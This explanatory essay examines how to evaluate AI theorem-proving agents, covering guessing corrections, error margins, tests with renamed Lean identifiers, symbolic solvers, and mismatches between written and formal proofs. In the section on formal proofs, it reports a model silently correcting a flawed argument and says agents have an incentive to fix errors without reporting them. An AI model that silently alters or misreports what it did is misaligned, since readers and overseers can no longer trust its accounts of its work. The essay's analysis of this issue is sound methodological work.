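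With the best cheat sheet, the main model got 95.9% of the true implications and 63.4% of the false ones right, so the better estimate of the share it knew is 59.3%. If it knew both kinds equally well, then among the items it didn't know, it answered "true" on about 78% without the cheat sheet and about 90% with it. On that assumption, the cheat sheet added knowledge but didn't correct the model's bias toward "true", although Cázares says it did.

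Neither formula removes credit for informed guesses. The decision tree that used five surface features and no algebra scored 80% on one set, and the same score on a balanced test would count as knowing 60% of the answers. Requiring a certificate solves both problems, because a guess without a proof scores nothing. A lucky guess can still help an agent, because the agent then uses its budget on the correct side from the start.

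### Separate rates for proofs and disproofs

Two of Cázares's other cheat sheets, AN36 and AN39, had the same total score on 50 problems:

| Cheat sheet | True implications right | False implications right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN36 | 12 of 24 | 23 of 26 | 35 of 50 |
| AN39 | 22 of 24 | 13 of 26 | 35 of 50 |

AN36 and AN39 both scored 70% overall, but they could score very differently on other problems. If 90% of the statements were true and their success rates on true and false statements stayed the same, AN36 would score about 54% and AN39 about 87%.

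These answers had no certificates, so the difference may come only from which answer the model defaulted to when it could not determine the right one. By the better estimate, it answered 38% of the questions correctly without guessing with AN36, and 42% with AN39. If two agents had produced the same counts with accepted certificates, the first would be better at finding counterexamples and the second at finding proofs, because favoring one answer does not raise the score when a certificate is required. A designer who reported only the total would miss this difference.

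For open conjectures, a designer can count proofs and disproofs but can't calculate separate success rates for true and false statements, because nobody knows how many of the unsolved statements are true. An agent that settles ten conjectures, all by disproof, may be poor at finding proofs, or the list may contain few true conjectures easy enough for it to prove.

### Error margins

Rózsa, Kissas's solver for magma equations, solved 199 of the 200 final problems, or 99.5%. The usual textbook margin for such a percentage gives a range of 98.5% to 100.5%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p on n problems, its limits are

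(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 199 of 200, it runs from about 97.2% to 99.9%. A perfect 200 of 200 gives 98.1% to 100%. The two intervals overlap, and since the entries faced the same problems, Rózsa differs from a perfect entry on just one problem. That is far too little to show which solver is better.

The interval accounts only for chance in drawing 200 problems from a larger pool of the same kind, not for the choice of pool. On the set of false implications that mostly need infinite countermodels, Rózsa solved 147 of 821, with an interval of 15.4% to 20.7%. Both results are accurate for the same program. The choice of problems also affected Cázares's best cheat sheet, which scored 55.5% on the organizers' benchmark even though its interval on the set of 400 problems was 75.0% to 82.9%.

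The formula also assumes that the problems are independent, but results on related problems tend to match. In Kissas's breakdown of the 821 implications, four starting laws had 36 or 37 problems each, and Rózsa solved all but one problem for each law. It also solved all four problems from two other laws, which had two each, but none of the 670 from the remaining 104 laws. The results therefore carry much less information than results on 821 unrelated problems would, and the interval understates the real uncertainty.

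Repeating a run can also change the score. Cázares ran one cheat sheet twice with the same settings, including one meant to remove randomness, and got 73.9% and 79.7%. Picking the best of many versions also inflates the score. If 40 cheat sheets all had a true accuracy of 65% and their errors were independent, the best of them would typically score about 80% on a test of 50 problems. A designer can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

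### Removing the names

Many Lean names describe what they refer to, so a model may recognize a theorem from its training data instead of working out a proof. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that Buzzard co-wrote. Players start with a few axioms for the natural numbers and prove the basic facts of arithmetic one at a time. Li replaced the names with random strings but left the logic unchanged. The following example does the same with invented words:

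```lean
inductive Vok where
  | mip : Vok
  | tras : Vok → Vok

open Vok

def qel (a : Vok) : Vok → Vok
  | mip => a
  | tras b => tras (qel a b)

theorem gub (a : Vok) : qel mip a = a := by
  induction a with
  | mip => rfl
  | tras b ih => rw [qel, ih]
```

Here `Vok` is the type of natural numbers, `mip` is 0, `tras` adds 1, and `qel` is addition. The theorem is that 0 + a = a, and the proof is the usual induction.

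Li tested models on 68 problems from the game at six noise levels, from the original names to completely random ones. At the four levels in between, the program changed roughly 2%, 10%, 28% and 57% of the characters. Each model received the definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics, which excluded automatic ones such as `simp`. It tried each problem five times at each level and saw no error messages.

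Li plots the success rates without listing them, and uses p-values to test whether each model's rate changed with the noise level. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the noise had no effect. Li counts a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Model | Type | p-value for success rate | Li's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 | Significant drop |
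| GPT-4o | General | 0.0242 | Significant drop |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.0863 | No significant drop |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.1573 | No significant drop |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialized prover | 0.3077 | No significant drop |

All five models took significantly longer on the renamed problems. Partly garbled names sometimes hurt performance more than random ones, perhaps because a half-familiar name misled the model.

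Li concludes that the two general models relied on matching familiar patterns, while the other three kept the same accuracy. Familiar names clearly helped the two general models, but their drop in accuracy doesn't show that the proofs they still found came from pattern matching. The claim about the other three is too strong, because a nonsignificant result doesn't establish that nothing changed. GPT-5's result only just missed the significance threshold, and a larger experiment might have found a drop.

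Besides removing meaning, random names are harder to write. A model has to copy them exactly, and a random string usually takes more tokens than an ordinary word of the same length. This could explain some of the slowdown and some of the errors. Replacing the names with ordinary but unrelated words, such as "lamp" for addition, would help separate this effect from the loss of meaning.

The experiment tests recall of names better than recall of proofs. A proof of the original theorem becomes a proof of the renamed one if you rename everything in it the same way. A model that recognizes `Vok` as the natural numbers can therefore reuse a memorized proof. Li acknowledges this, and reports that no model's output mentioned the original names or the theory behind the game. But a model could make the connection without writing it down. A stricter test would use axioms that describe something unfamiliar,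 so there would be no known proof to translate.

### Does a symbolic solver reason?

A symbolic prover works with the structure of expressions, so renaming them should not affect it. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) compares several such provers on 74 statements from the same game. The researchers still had to prevent recall, because one prover, Aesop, could use library facts about natural numbers. They did not let it apply a fact automatically until the level where players prove that fact.

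The question of reasoning is sharper for Rózsa, because it needed no language model for its 199 solutions. The case for calling this reasoning is that Rózsa does what a mathematician would do with the same problem. It derives new equations from old ones, proves a useful lemma and applies it, or constructs an example and checks it. Few teachers would doubt that a student who handed in the same derivations had reasoned. Nobody gave Rózsa the answers to the final problems, and Lean accepted every certificate it submitted.

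However, a person chose every method and the order in which to try them, after practicing on more than 2,000 public problems. Rózsa can't invent a new kind of countermodel when its list of methods runs out. For infinite countermodels, it had only one construction and its mirror image. It also can't do anything outside its small area of mathematics.

Both sides describe the program correctly but mean different things by "reasoning". Rózsa reasons if the word means producing valid arguments for new problems. But if it means working out how to approach an unfamiliar kind of problem, Kissas and the mathematicians whose methods he used did much of the reasoning.

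A language model that solved 199 of the same problems might have had original ideas, but its score would not be evidence of them, because a fixed list of searches solves as many. The implications that need infinite countermodels would be a better test. A theory that the agent's developers had never seen would also be better, because they couldn't have prepared methods for it.

### Does a formal proof vouch for the written one?

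Agents often submit an explanation in English along with a Lean proof, and a reader may take the explanation as a record of the agent's reasoning. Lean checks only the code. Bastounis and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They wrote a false proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, along these lines:

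```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by
    ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A written proof can be wrong even when the theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct. An agent that must produce code that compiles has a strong incentive to fix errors in the written argument without reporting them.

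The main example Bastounis and colleagues give is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and whose velocity grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced the result in September 2026 with a Lean proof, which gave mathematicians confidence in it, according to Quanta Magazine. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and describe two mismatches in detail.

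The first is in Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem needs them up to order m + 5. Both proofs break F into waves and add up one term per wave. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in Lean, where |k| is the wave's frequency. In two dimensions both sums are finite, so this step looks sound in the paper too. The Lean estimate is weaker, but the Lean proof reaches the final theorem without the stronger one.

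The second mismatch is in a bound on the fluid's pressure. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same operation and gets a different bound. Someone formalizing a paper might well make such a change to avoid proving the published theorem first, but this means Lean never checked this part of the written argument.

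Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Reed (2026) reports on the news site El-Balad.com that Anders Hansen, one of the three, repeated this to the press, although the report's headline calls the mismatch a "proof error". In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett discusses the separate objection that the result qualifies for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

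OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It could argue that it promised, in its code repository, formalizations of the paper's "results", which needn't mean every step of every proof. But Lemma 8.6 is also one of the paper's results, and the closest Lean theorem is weaker.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can always decide whether a text has a faithful translation. For example, a text might define a number as the least n for which some equation has no solution. In general, no program can determine whether such an n exists, and if there is none, Lean's standard definition returns 0 without an error. This rules out only a program that works for every text, so a person or a program may still be able to confirm that a particular translation is right.

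A Lean proof can therefore support a written argument to the extent that someone has matched the two step by step. A benchmark that scores explanations has to grade them separately, but one that scores only whether the agent settled the statement can ignore them. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* takes the latter approach for its own results. It calls the Lean file "the authoritative artifact" and offers the English proofs as help with wording.

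### What a failure shows

An agent that runs out of time on a prove-or-disprove task may have chosen the wrong answer and attempted an impossible proof, or it may have chosen the right answer and lacked one lemma. Both runs score zero, so the success rate does not distinguish a wrong judgment from a nearly complete proof.

Kissas distinguishes three ways for a solver to fail. It may find no certificate, find one that fails its own checks (for instance, because the file is too large), or submit one that the judge rejects. Rózsa failed once, because it found no certificate. It had searched every table with two or three elements, which rules out countermodels of those sizes but not larger ones. One of its proof searches stopped with 6,644 pairs of equations unprocessed, and nobody knows whether any of them would have led to a proof.

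Rózsa answered "true" 99 times and "false" 100 times, so if the organizers split the 200 problems evenly, the missing implication is true. That would be evidence about how they built the set, and it would not help anyone prove the implication.

The 674 failures on the set with infinite countermodels are harder to read. Kissas lists four possible reasons for each failure, all concerning the one infinite magma that Rózsa could try:

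- The magma doesn't satisfy the first law.
- The magma satisfies both laws.
- The magma is a countermodel, but Rózsa didn't find values for which the second law fails.
- The magma is a countermodel, but Rózsa couldn't prove that the first law always holds.

In the first two cases, a longer search with the same magma can't help. In the third, Rózsa tries only five elements of the magma, so it would need to test more values or compare the results more carefully. In the fourth, more time for the proof might be enough. The logs don't show how many failures belong to each case.

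A designer can learn more by asking the agent to state, before its time runs out, whether it thinks the property is true, and by recording that answer separately from the score. The designer can also rerun the failed tasks with one change, such as telling the agent which side to prove, giving it a lemma or doubling its budget. Some tasks will succeed the second time by luck, so the designer also needs a rerun with no change. If an agent failed 60 tasks, then solved 6 of them in an unchanged rerun and 21 when told which side to prove, about 15 of the 60 failures came from not knowing whether the property was true.

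For an open conjecture, the designer can't give the agent the answer or the missing lemma, because nobody knows them. The designer can still give the agent a larger budget, but another failure would still not settle the conjecture. A long, unsuccessful search for a counterexample may make a conjecture a little more plausible, but the refuted conjecture about Sierpiński numbers shows how weak such evidence can be.
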